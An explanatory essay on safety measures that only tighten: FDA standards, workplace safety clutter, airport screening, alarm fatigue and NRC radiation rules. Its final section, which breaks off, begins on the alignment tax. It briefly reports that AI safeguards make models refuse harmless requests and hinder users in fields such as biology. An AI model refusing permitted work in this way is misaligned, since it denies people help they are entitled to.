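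More recent exceptions have drawn the opposite complaint. *Rethinking Innovation at FDA* (Sachs, Price and Zettler, 2024) describes several controversial approvals that the agency defended partly by saying they would encourage innovation, which is not obviously part of deciding whether a drug is safe and effective. An earlier survey of 912 applications found that the FDA did not consistently cite its past reasoning, and that it approved some drugs on a later review after reinterpreting old evidence, without new data. The FDA can therefore loosen its standards on quite weak evidence, at least for one drug at a time.

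In January 2026 the FDA proposed a more general change, in draft guidance on Bayesian trials. A Bayesian analysis combines a trial's results with earlier evidence, such as findings from previous trials or from adults when the new patients are children. Under the draft, when a company brings substantial prior information, the agency would no longer insist on the conventional way of controlling the chance of passing a useless drug. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, call this a major break from the past. The company and the agency could agree on another standard of success, including one that weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, much as Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed.

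It is uncertain how much this will loosen in practice. The document is a draft that does not bind the agency, and it keeps the conventional control for trials without substantial prior information. Witold Więcek, one of the three, pointed out in a blog post that the passage on weighing the two harms is a single paragraph, too general for a company to design a trial around. He also noted that the FDA had planned the guidance years earlier, so it is unlikely to be a product of the current administration. That makes it a more interesting case for the question of ratchets, because a statistical convention began to ease through routine work, without a crisis forcing it.

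The FDA can still suddenly become more cautious. In February 2026, the head of its vaccine division refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with the high-dose vaccines that older adults receive. The agency reversed that decision about a week later.

Congress created the clearest ratchet in this history. A 1958 law, the Delaney Amendment, required a ban on any substance that caused cancer in even one type of animal, however extreme the dose. The law applied to more substances as laboratories learned to detect smaller risks, and it made no exception for negligible risks. Henninger reports that in 1986 the FDA wanted to reclassify certain cosmetic dyes as safe. A scientific panel had estimated the cancer risk from one of them, orange dye no. 17, at no more than 1 in 19 billion. The advocacy group Public Citizen went to court and blocked the change.

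## When does a safety measure stop protecting anyone?

The Delaney Amendment kept even the weakest carcinogens off the market, as its text required. Other safeguards stop protecting anyone. People still fill in the form or take off their shoes, but nobody would be in more danger if they stopped.

Most safety measures that no longer protect anyone were sensible once. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for Queensland's workplace safety regulator, describes a company whose drivers had to write their route and rest stops on a form and get a manager to sign it. A couple of years later the company fitted its vehicles with trackers, which an operations centre watched day and night, but drivers still had to fill in the form. When Provan asked why, staff told him they needed to know where people were, then admitted that they probably didn't need the form any more.

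A measure can also lose its value when someone else is already doing it. In *How to reduce safety clutter*, a Safety Labs by Slice podcast interview, the safety researcher Drew Rae of Griffith University recalls a subcontractor's worker who had to sit through five inductions before he could start. The client gave a general induction and one for the project, the contractor did the same, and the site added its own. Everyone had acted reasonably, since the client and the contractor each had to show auditors that the worker had been through its induction.

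Other measures are applied to jobs they don't fit. Rae heard of a manager who had to confirm that a site followed all ten of the company's safety rules, including the one on working at height. Because nobody there was working at height, he asked them to put up a ladder so he could check that rule.

People carry out some safety measures just to create a record. At one mine, managers told Provan that workers filled in hundreds of hazard cards a day. Workers use these cards, often called "Take 5s", to pause before a job, look for hazards and deal with them. Provan asked how the managers knew the cards worked, and they answered that people filled them in. They then went through a month's cards, about 8,000, and found hazards listed on only two. Both were from the same worker, who had found a machine broken on two consecutive days. On the third day it was still broken, but the job couldn't wait,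 so he did it and ticked the boxes.

The managers received only two warnings in a month, and neither had any effect, which shows that they were counting the cards without reading them. The other 7,998 cards may still have been useful, because a worker who spots a loose cable and fixes it might honestly tick "no hazards".

### Safety clutter

In 2018 Rae, Provan and two colleagues named this problem safety clutter, meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that people maintain in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. They described three ways it arises. The five inductions are an example of duplication. The ladder is an example of generalisation, which is applying a rule beyond the jobs it was meant for. Having to check the fuel cap on an electric car is an example of over-specification, which is adding detail to a procedure after each mishap until it no longer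 fits the next job.

Rae's group drew its conclusions about clutter from fieldwork for other projects, not from a dedicated study. Rae told Safety Labs by Slice that the researchers had spent weeks or months at a time on work sites and pooled what they had seen. They then asked safety practitioners which of the tentative conclusions they recognised and which they disputed. This is a reasonable way to learn how clutter arises, but it can't measure how much of a typical company's safety work is clutter.

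In *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article on the website of the software company myosh, Rae's colleague Mohammed Ibrahim Shire said that in every organisation they studied, people could add a safety activity without evidence but needed strong evidence to remove one. He called this a "ratchet effect". Rae first noticed it when a company's general manager for safety complained to him about Take 5s. The manager could have introduced the cards on a whim, but to drop them he needed the board's approval and proof that they weren't working.

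Companies may keep a safety activity even after a trial shows that it does not work. The 2018 paper suggested that companies run controlled trials of removing an activity, but Rae now says the evidence increasingly goes against this advice. His group has run such trials, and he believes they showed quite conclusively that certain activities do not work as people think and are detrimental. The companies that hosted the trials still use those activities.

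People who run construction companies tend to blame the law for their keeping safety measures that no longer protect anyone. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in Australian construction, from contractors, clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. An employers' representative said that a business threatened with prosecution naturally asks its lawyer how to avoid it. One of the regulators agreed that companies keep old policies because they fear being held to account if they change one and an accident follows. Rae doubts that the paperwork is much of a legal defence. Companies have often told him that the regulator wanted a document, only for the regulator to tell him that it did not. He thinks companies cite the law because it sounds more respectable than saying they are afraid of criticism. The two explanations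 call for different remedies. If Rae is right, changing the law won't help much, but a frank conversation with the regulator might.

Lim and colleagues also heard how one unread safeguard leads to another. Australian builders must write a "safe work method statement" for high-risk jobs. After each incident someone adds to it and nobody removes anything, so a short document grows to 30 pages or, by one account, 60 to 90. Since no one reads a document that long, companies add Take 5 cards to cover the same hazards. The employers' representative who described this knew that the card repeated the statement, but the company kept both.

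A year later Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, tried to sort clutter into types that a manager could recognise. They held three day-long discussions with 29 experienced construction professionals, and one researcher spent about 200 hours on 11 building and utility sites, following 26 people through their shifts. Nine of the 11 types they identified are faults in how people carry out an otherwise useful activity. One crew began its first meeting at 6:25 in the morning and, after two more meetings, started work at 9:25. One permit needed signatures from four departments, only one of which had any relevant oversight. The other two types are activities based on a disproved assumption and activities that have outlived their purpose.

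Holding a safety meeting once, at the place where the work will happen, may often be better than either keeping it as it is or scrapping it. But nine types out of 11 is not necessarily the same share of cases, because the researchers chose their sites for variety and did not measure how common each type is.

### Annoyance or harm?

Neither construction study measured injuries. Lim and colleagues reported what their interviewees believed the consequences were, and Raheemy and colleagues said they had not tested whether any activity improves safety or whether removing clutter would prevent deaths. The construction firms and other industry bodies that funded the Australian study might also welcome less paperwork, although the union representatives complained about it too.

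Provan told his Queensland audience that clutter makes organisations less safe. His co-author Rae was more cautious, telling Safety Labs by Slice that harm is "probably where we've got least evidence". If clutter does cause harm, it most likely does so by taking up time. A contractor in the Australian interviews said that in some weeks he spent perhaps 70% of his time on administration and 30% seeing what was happening on site. Rae describes supervisors who leave the floor at midday to prepare the next day's paperwork. If supervisors prevent accidents by being on the floor, their absence makes work less safe, but nobody has measured by how much.

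The time clutter takes also depends on how seriously people take it. If workers spent five minutes on each of the mine's 8,000 cards, they spent 667 hours a month, the working time of about four people. If they had stopped believing in the cards and ticked each one in thirty seconds, they spent only 67 hours, but the cards were useless.

The closest thing to a test is *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022), which compared periods on a large construction project when Take 5 cards were compulsory, optional and banned. The researchers watched the work and interviewed the crews. They looked at each way the cards might prevent accidents, such as better planning or more alert workers, and found no evidence for any of them. They did not compare accident rates, and a single project would have had too few serious accidents for a comparison to mean much. The study is good evidence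 that the cards did not change how people worked, but it is not evidence that they hurt anyone.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) suggests why a procedure can fail to stop dangerous work even when workers know it well. The study drew on three months at a water company, including shifts with six repair crews. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to another crew with better equipment or more suitable skills. They rarely stopped because a procedure required it. If one crew couldn't follow the procedure at a particular burst pipe, the next crew probably couldn't either, so handing over the job would only delay the repair.

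Griffith researchers also worked with Logan Water, a Queensland utility. According to the Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity through safety decluttering*, they found that documents had little to do with keeping its crews safe, and that removing clutter improved productivity, workmanship and the way teams talked about safety. The source is a trade body, and these benefits don't include a fall in injuries.

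### Shoes and liquids at the airport

Most people encounter this problem at airports. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel protected without reducing the risk much, and both his critics and his admirers have applied it to making passengers take off their shoes.

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, and passengers and crew overpowered him. American screeners responded by asking some passengers to remove their shoes, and in August 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required nearly everyone to do so. Almost 19 years later, on 8 July 2025, Secretary of Homeland Security Kristi Noem ended the rule, citing better screening technology and the other layers of security at airports.

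The TSA began easing its shoe-removal rule in 2011, when it let passengers who had passed a background check keep their shoes on. It soon exempted young children and people over 75 as well. These exceptions were sensible because they directed attention to the passengers the agency knew least about. But the agency had set no criterion for ending the rule when it adopted it, so everyone else could not know what would end it.

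Meanwhile terrorists tried other hiding places. On Christmas Day 2009 a man who had boarded in Amsterdam tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives sewn into his underwear, which a search of shoes would not have found. Measures aimed at the last attack generally have this weakness, but they still do some good if they force an attacker to use a less reliable bomb.

The limit on liquids also followed a real threat. In August 2006 British police arrested a group who planned to destroy transatlantic flights with liquid explosives in soft-drink bottles. Governments first banned nearly all liquids from cabins and then allowed containers of up to 100 millilitres, or 3.4 ounces in the United States. A scanner that can tell explosives from shampoo would fairly clearly justify loosening the limit. Some British airports installed such scanners and dropped the limit, but in June 2024 the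 government reimposed it at six of them while it dealt with problems in the equipment. In July 2025 Edinburgh and Birmingham began allowing containers of up to two litres. The United States kept its limit after ending the shoe rule, but Noem said that month that the limit might be the next to change.

### Travellers who drove instead

Airport screening takes time, and some passengers respond by driving, which is far more dangerous per mile than flying. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, economists at Cornell University, tried to count the resulting deaths in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007). They studied the screening of all checked bags for explosives, which Congress required by the end of 2002, rather than the screening of shoes.

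Airports began this screening at different times, so the economists could compare passenger numbers at airports with and without it. They found that the screening cut passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% on flights from the 50 busiest airports. Their other work had estimated that every million fewer air passengers meant about 15 more road deaths, so they calculated that the screening led to about 129 more road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

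The first step is stronger, because the staggered start separates the effect of screening from the effects of the recession and fear of flying, which hit all airports. The death estimate in the second step looks too high. At the time, about 1.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles. To cause 15 deaths at that rate, a million lost passengers would have to add a billion miles of driving, or 1,000 miles each, with nobody sharing a car. But the travellers most likely to switch to driving are those making short trips, for whom an extra hour at the airport matters most, and some of the others would have stayed at home. If the 8.6 million lost passengers each drove 300 miles, with three people to every two cars, about 26 more people would have died in the quarter.

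Even that is about 100 deaths a year if the effect lasted, which it might not have, since people get used to queues and airports get faster. Whether that is too many depends on how many deaths the screening prevented. In 1988 a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. If baggage screening caused 100 road deaths a year, it would have to prevent a disaster of that size at least once every two or three years to prevent more deaths than it caused. At the economists' rate of about 500 a year, it would have to prevent nearly two a year.

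In a separate study, the same three economists estimated that as many as 2,300 people died because travellers drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001. This estimate covers the whole response to the attacks, including fear of flying, though people sometimes attribute all of the deaths to airport security.

### Alarms that doctors dismiss

Hospitals offer better evidence that a surplus of warnings can be dangerous, because their computers record what doctors do with each one. When people get many alarms that don't matter, they start to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue. (People may stop believing public warnings for much the same reason.)

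Karen Nanji and colleagues (2018) examined three years of warnings from the prescribing system of a 793-bed American teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73% of the warnings about allergies, interactions between drugs and duplicate prescriptions. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides medically justified. The share was 98% for warnings about duplicate drugs and about 2% for advice to change a drug because of the patient's weak kidneys.

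Doctors who dismiss duplicate-drug warnings are correcting a bad alarm, so a high override rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But the habit may carry over to the kidney warnings, where it can do harm. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) followed overrides in intensive care and found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 unjustified overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 justified ones. Neither study proves that the useless warnings caused doctors to ignore the useful ones, since a doctor might have overridden the kidney advice anyway. Still, the hospital findings connect ignored safeguards to injured patients, which none of the construction findings do.

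### Why an empty-looking measure may still work

A search that finds nothing, like a decade without accidents, can mean either that the safeguard works or that it isn't needed. If terrorists know that screeners will X-ray their shoes, they won't hide bombs in them, so the screeners will have found none after 19 years.

A search can deter attackers without being good at finding things, as long as they think it is. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The investigators knew the system's weak points, and a real attacker would not know whether he would get through. Still, this kind of deterrence depends on the screeners' reputation, which the published test results could only damage.

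Comparing places with and without a rule is more informative than counting what screeners find. Many European airports let most passengers keep their shoes on throughout those years, and no shoe bomb destroyed an airliner leaving one of them. This is only weak evidence against the American rule, because such attacks are so rare that we would expect the same result even if the rule had some value.

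Workers' opinions are weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose one construction worker in 10,000 would die each year without a certain check, which is roughly the actual American death rate, and the check prevents all of these deaths. A crew of 50 could skip the check for ten years and still have a 95% chance of no deaths. They would then sincerely report, from their own experience, that the check was a waste of time.

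Workers can also be wrong when they say a measure is useful. Rae says people tell the safety manager they like his procedures because it is prudent to say so, and in the Take 5 trial some workers thought the cards were useful, but only for other people. Specialists' opinions don't settle the matter either. When Provan asked a company's safety team of about 150 people to rate some 25 of its safety practices, more than half the practices got a neutral score.

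But workers do know whether anyone reads a form, whether a machine gets repaired after they report it, and whether they filled in the week's cards on Sunday afternoon. A card that a worker completes before seeing the job can't warn him of anything he will find there, however rare the accident it was meant to prevent.

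## Did radiation protection become a rule that could only tighten?

Researchers can learn that nobody reads a hazard card by watching people at work, but radiation safeguards are harder to judge. The model behind them implies that every reduction in dose prevents some cancer, however low the dose already is, so a regulator who follows it never reaches a point where more protection stops helping.

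### Dose limits and the straight line

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian reactors and radioactive materials in the United States. It measures doses in rem, a unit that accounts for how much harm each kind of radiation does to the body. It limits doses to 5 rem a year for workers at licensed sites and 100 millirem (a tenth of a rem) a year for members of the public. An average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

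Some injuries, such as skin burns, happen only above a certain dose, so a limit set below that dose prevents them entirely. For cancer, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. With the figure that the NRC uses in its latest proposal,

added lifetime risk of fatal cancer = 0.0005 × dose in rem.

The evidence for the straight-line model comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, and it is good down to about 10 rem. Below that, the predicted effect is too small to distinguish from chance variation in ordinary cancers. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 1 rem. The model predicts 50 extra deaths, but about 20,000 of these people will die of cancer anyway, and that number typically varies by about 126 through chance alone. When the NRC adopted the model in 1991, it conceded that nobody had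 firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer.

Much larger studies of radiation workers have since started to fill the gap. "A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA" (*Nuclear News*, 2026) reports that two of them, still under way, have so far found a linear relationship between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses. The NRC itself cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The model is unproven at a few millirem, as critics say, but a threshold high enough to make doses at the worker limit harmless looks unlikely.

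That matters because 5 rem is not a safe dose. By the formula above, a worker who received the full 5 rem in one year would add 1 in 400 to his lifetime risk of fatal cancer. That is about 25 times the yearly risk of being killed on an American construction site, though the cancer would usually come decades later. The NRC says it set the limit so that radiation workers would face roughly the same risk of death as people in other industries. On these figures, that holds only if nearly all radiation workers receive far less than the limit.

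### A duty with no stopping point

A rule called ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", kept doses well below the legal limit. It requires continued reductions below that limit as far as is reasonable. It grew out of a 1959 recommendation by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, to keep doses "as low as practicable". American regulators introduced ALARA in 1971.

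Suppose ten workers each receive 400 millirem a year from a radioactive pipe, and each layer of shielding halves the dose. Their collective dose, the number of people multiplied by the average dose, is 4 person-rem a year. The first layer removes 2 person-rem a year, the second 1, and the third half of one, but the dose never reaches zero. Under the linear model every layer prevents some cancer, so the only limit on the shielding is what someone decides is "reasonably" achievable.

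The NRC values avoiding one person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, a figure that could settle how many layers to install. It gets this figure by multiplying the value of preventing a death by the cancer risk per rem. At that rate, the first layer is worth $10,400 a year, the second $5,200 and the third $2,600. If each layer costs $4,000 a year, the operator should install only two.

According to the NRC, operators differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem, but their benchmarks are generally well above $5,200. It says the test of reasonableness gradually turned into an expectation that companies would use any available means of reducing dose, partly because they feared enforcement. The result, it says, was dose reduction "without a reasonable stopping point". The NRC wrote this under a presidential order to reconsider the rule, which is a reason for some caution, but it was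 also describing its own failure. As with the paperwork that construction companies keep for fear of the regulator, the excess seems to come from firms doing more than the rule required.

In principle, ALARA can loosen as well as tighten, since less shielding is reasonable when shielding gets more expensive. But a manager who let doses rise would presumably have to explain to an inspector why last year's dose was no longer achievable, while nobody would ask him to explain a lower dose.

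The NRC has, however, repeatedly chosen not to tighten its numerical limits. Around 1990 the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC declined to follow. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended preparing the case for a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. The staff continued with other revisions until 2016, when the NRC dropped the project; most people who commented had doubted that the changes were worth their cost. The NRC has also kept its limit for the lens of the eye at 15 rem a year, although advisory bodies now recommend 5. These decisions suggest that any ratchet was in the open-ended duty to reduce doses below the limits rather than the limits themselves.

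### Did safety rules make nuclear plants expensive?

The best-known charge of ratcheting in nuclear regulation predates the present dispute over ALARA. Bernard Cohen, a University of Pittsburgh physicist who supported nuclear power, made it in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He wrote that regulators added requirements throughout the 1970s without withdrawing early ones that experience had shown to be too strict, and he compared them to someone tightening a bolt with a ratchet wrench. He claimed that this had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

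Cohen cited an estimate that the new requirements of the 1970s had increased the steel in a plant by 41% and the concrete by 27%. Increases of that size cannot explain a quadrupling of cost, so most of the rise must have come from elsewhere. Cohen attributed it to longer construction, during which interest accumulated and builders had to redo work when the rules changed.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) provide a test of this in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering services and labour supervision, made up 72% of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only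 part of the increase.

These findings rule out the simplest version of Cohen's charge, that costs rose because regulators demanded more equipment, but they are consistent with much of his own version. Indirect costs include an engineer's work redrawing a pipe, whether the rules changed or the first drawing was wrong, and the 72% figure does not separate the two. Regulation probably accounts for a substantial share of the increase, but the findings do not justify attributing all of it to regulation.

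Cohen's evidence also has little bearing on ALARA in particular. A containment building protects people from accidents, while ALARA mainly concerns the small doses that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation. Someone could think the accident rules of the 1970s were excessive and ALARA cheap, or the reverse.

### From refused petitions to a presidential order

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to stop basing its rules on the linear model. The petitioners wanted to double the worker limit to 10 rem and raise the public limit a hundredfold to match. They also wanted to end the lower limits for children and pregnant women, and to remove ALARA, because they believed low doses of radiation are good for people.

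The NRC refused in August 2021, after six and a half years. It found no compelling evidence that low doses are beneficial and noted that no authoritative scientific body supported regulating on that basis. It answered the complaint that ALARA was driving up costs by saying that a company had only to take reasonable measures, not reduce doses to an absolute minimum. The wait was long, but the refusal is little evidence of a ratchet. The petitioners asked for an enormous change on weak evidence, and a regulator with no bias towards caution should have refused it too.

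On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order required the agency to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider replacing them with fixed limits. It said the existing model lacked a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics's science policy newsletter. About two months later the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory argued for eliminating ALARA and raising the dose limits. By July 2026 the department had stopped using ALARA, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*.

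The NRC announced its own proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it two weeks later. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) said that, if finalized, it would be the most significant revision of the radiation standards since 1991. The proposal would remove ALARA but would keep the linear model because the agency found no scientifically supported alternative. The agency also rejected a system in which any dose under the limit would count as safe. *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the version of the firm's article on the legal news site Mondaq, adds that keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court, because little new evidence has appeared since the agency upheld the model in 2021.

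So the science had hardly changed between the refusal and the proposal. The NRC maintains that its 2021 description of ALARA "remains true today", but says it has since recognised problems in how companies and inspectors apply ALARA. The president's order was the new factor; petitioners had already complained about the costs of ALARA in 2015.

The NRC refused requests to extend the comment period, which closed on 31 August. By early November 2026 it had apparently not issued a final radiation rule. Other rules it had finalised under the same order suggest that the radiation rule's text could still change. In October the agency added a subsection to one rule to answer fears about lower safety standards, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. It also dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers from a rule on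 licensing hearings published on 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

### What the proposal would change

In its press release, the NRC (2026) said that its dose limits "remain unchanged". The numerical limits do stay the same, but the proposal also creates new ways to exceed them.

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model of cancer risk | Linear, no threshold | Linear, with less weight on the lack of a threshold |
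| Worker limit | 5 rem a year | 5 rem, or up to 10 in one year if the five-year average stays below 5 |
| Public limit | 100 millirem a year | 100 millirem, with higher limits on request in particular cases |
| Duty below the limits | ALARA | A "graded approach", with set actions at set doses |
| Constraint on radioactive releases | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem, or more if a company shows that reductions would cost too much |

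The graded approach consists mostly of steps the rules already require. A worker who might receive over 100 millirem a year must have training, and one who might receive over 500 must have his dose monitored. Above that, a company could forgo any further protection that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. Companies could also keep their present programmes.

The constraint on releases covers the gases and liquids a site discharges in normal operation. The dose is an estimate for an imaginary neighbour who eats, drinks and breathes as much of the material as anyone plausibly could. Over 70 years, 10 millirem a year adds up to 0.7 rem, which carries a fatal cancer risk of 3.5 in 10,000. At 25 millirem a year, the risk is nearly 9 in 10,000. The ordinary risk of dying of cancer is about 2,000 in 10,000, so the increase is small for any one person. Older studies of 412 sites found that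 most exposed their neighbours to no more than 1 millirem a year and none exceeded 10, which suggests that few existing sites need a limit above 10 millirem.

A company that exceeded 25 millirem would have to report it and consider corrections. If the corrections cost too much, it could propose a higher constraint, up to the public limit of 100 millirem. An NRC official said at a public meeting that companies would still have to monitor and record their releases "down to zero", according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT 2026).

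The NRC holds that reducing public doses below 100 millirem is not necessary in itself and serves only to keep companies from breaching the limit. But under the linear model, which the NRC has kept, reducing doses from 90 millirem to 10 prevents some deaths. The NRC can reasonably reply that preventing them may cost too much, and its price per person-rem is a good way to check. However, its planned guidance would let companies skip that calculation for public doses under 25 millirem. If 100,000 people each received 20 millirem a year, the annual total would be 2,000 person-rem, worth $10.4 million at the NRC's own price and enough to cause one expected death. This example is extreme, because real neighbours receive much less than the imaginary one, but it shows how a threshold for each person overlooks small doses to many people.

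### A saving of $9.53 million a year

The NRC's draft analysis estimates smaller savings from its proposal to remove ALARA than one would expect if ALARA were as wasteful as its critics say. The whole proposal would save industry $9.53 million a year, and the NRC and the state regulators it works with about $950,000. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist (a specialist in radiation protection) at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that these savings are "quite small" next to annual operating costs. The NRC's paperwork estimates also suggest small savings. Industrial radiographers, who use radiation to look for flaws in welds and pipes, would save 33,264 hours a year, but the NRC estimates no reduction in paperwork under the section of the rules that covers power reactors.

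Bahadori thinks even the small saving could disappear if doses rose slightly and workers asked for more pay. At the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 1,830 person-rem in the combined dose would cancel the $9.53 million saving. Spread over 50,000 workers, that is 37 millirem each, less than 1% of the annual limit. If the price were adjusted for inflation since 2014, an even smaller increase would cancel the saving.

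That makes it important to know how much doses would rise. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) accuses the NRC of listing greater exposure as a benefit in its draft analysis without calculating it. The group, made up largely of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, says that exposure is a cost. It is right, but allowing higher doses can also save money, so a cost-benefit analysis needs to estimate both the added exposure and the savings.

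The small saving weakens the claim that ALARA is a heavy burden on plants running today. It is a much poorer guide to what ALARA has cost over fifty years, because repealing the rule now will not return any money a utility spent on unneeded concrete in 1980. The estimate is also low partly because the NRC expects existing plants to change very little.

New reactors could bring a larger saving. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that clearer requirements would inform how companies choose shielding and materials, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Savings on reactors that nobody has designed yet are hard to estimate, and the NRC acknowledges that it could not quantify everything in its analysis. The Breakthrough Institute's *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards* puts the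 total potential saving from reformed standards, including savings at existing reactors, at $4 billion to $70 billion. Savings of $9.53 million a year would take about 420 years to reach even the lower figure.

The institute favours nuclear power, and it warns that the savings are "not guaranteed" and depend on how regulators and companies respond. The estimate is also very imprecise, since the top of its range is more than seventeen times the bottom. Those who claim that ALARA makes new reactors expensive have not yet shown that it does, though the NRC's figure does not disprove the claim.

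### Would doses go up?

Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry. He agrees with the NRC about the linear model, and he objects to removing ALARA for that reason. If risk is proportional to dose, he argues, the removal lets companies expose workers and the public to more cancer-causing radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". He is particularly concerned about the looser constraint on releases. He also says that cancer rates are already rising among younger people, but this is a weaker argument because it does not show that an extra few millirem would do more harm than before.

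The industry replies that companies have their own reasons to keep doses low. Work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive because companies must restrict access and carry out more surveys. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said that plants would not "let everything run up to the limits". He is probably right about existing plants, which already have the equipment, staff and habits. It is less certain for a company designing its first reactor, which would still be deciding how much to spend on shielding. Since today's low doses came about under ALARA, they cannot show what companies would do without it.

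Some health physicists have mixed views. Bahadori supports the core of ALARA but agrees that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. He thinks the proposal is generally consistent with the science, but that it omits important studies supporting the linear model and overstates how cautious the model is. He would accept a dose below which companies need not reduce public exposure, provided the NRC consulted widely about the number. He also sees a benefit in strict release limits that has little to do with cancer. If he is right, they help the industry that complains about them, because permitted releases are so low that claims of nuclear plants harming their neighbours are easy to rebut, and even a small increase would make this harder.

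Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, thinks of ALARA as a "sweet spot" that takes account of circumstances, yet she favours the move to a graded approach and objects to the details. She would give workers their own dosimeters, the badges that record dose, at 100 millirem a year instead of 500. She does not see how the NRC can let workers exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime dose. The rules set no lifetime limit, so a worker who averaged just under 5 rem a year could accumulate nearly 200 rem in a 40-year career. That would add about 10 percentage points to his risk of fatal cancer, by the NRC's formula. Very few workers come near this dose, but under the proposal only the cost test and the company's own caution would prevent it.

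Martinez also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. She is not convinced that the proposal gets rid of subjectivity, because some of the changes may only replace it with "a different type of subjectivity". Under the release rules, for example, a company that exceeds the constraint must decide which corrections are worth their cost, and that decision depends heavily on what it assumes about its neighbours and its own expenses.

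### Abandonment or a targeted change?

*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) is an accurate headline about ALARA, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean radiation protection as a whole. The NRC would keep the numerical limits, the linear model, and the requirements for training, monitoring and warning signs. It resisted the parts of the president's order that the evidence did not support. For plants already operating, this is a targeted change, not the wholesale abandonment that critics of ratchets predict.

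The NRC could have made an even narrower change by keeping ALARA and writing into the rule a price at which a company may stop reducing doses. It already had such a price, which would answer its complaint that nobody knew when a dose was low enough. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA but decided that this would not solve the problem for good, because companies and inspectors had been reading "reasonably" as "possibly" for so long. That may be so, but under the proposal the price would appear only in guidance, as one acceptable method among others.

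The provision on public limits is the least targeted part of the proposal. Companies could ask for limits above 100 millirem case by case, with no stated maximum. The NRC asked the public whether to set one and whether to raise the general limit. The answers will determine whether the final rule only adds a stopping point to an open-ended duty or also loosens the limits that were supposed to make that duty unnecessary.

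Even a final rule would not remove ALARA everywhere at once. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) points out that the principle may also be written into licence conditions, technical specifications, purchasing contracts, state law and companies' own procedures. Each would need its own revision, and companies would still have to follow any that were left unchanged.

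## What do safeguards cost an AI model?

A developer can measure how a safeguard affects an AI model by copying the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it up, adding the safeguard to one copy and giving both copies the same test. The NRC had to estimate the cost of ALARA because nobody can run the same nuclear plant with and without the rule. Tests of AI models show that safeguards hinder most users only slightly, but they greatly hinder people in a few fields, above all biology.

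### The alignment tax

Researchers call the cost of making an AI system safe the alignment tax, or safety tax. The EA Forum's entry on the term defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system (roughly, one that does what people want) rather than an unaligned one. The entry draws on a 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who distinguished between getting developers to bear the tax, even if their rivals don't, and reducing it.

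The idea predates the talk, since the entry also lists a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in 2021.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. Safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless requests. One could count these refusals as lost performance, but a test of mathematics problems would not reveal them.

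| Cost | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Lost test score | Score without the safeguard − score with it |
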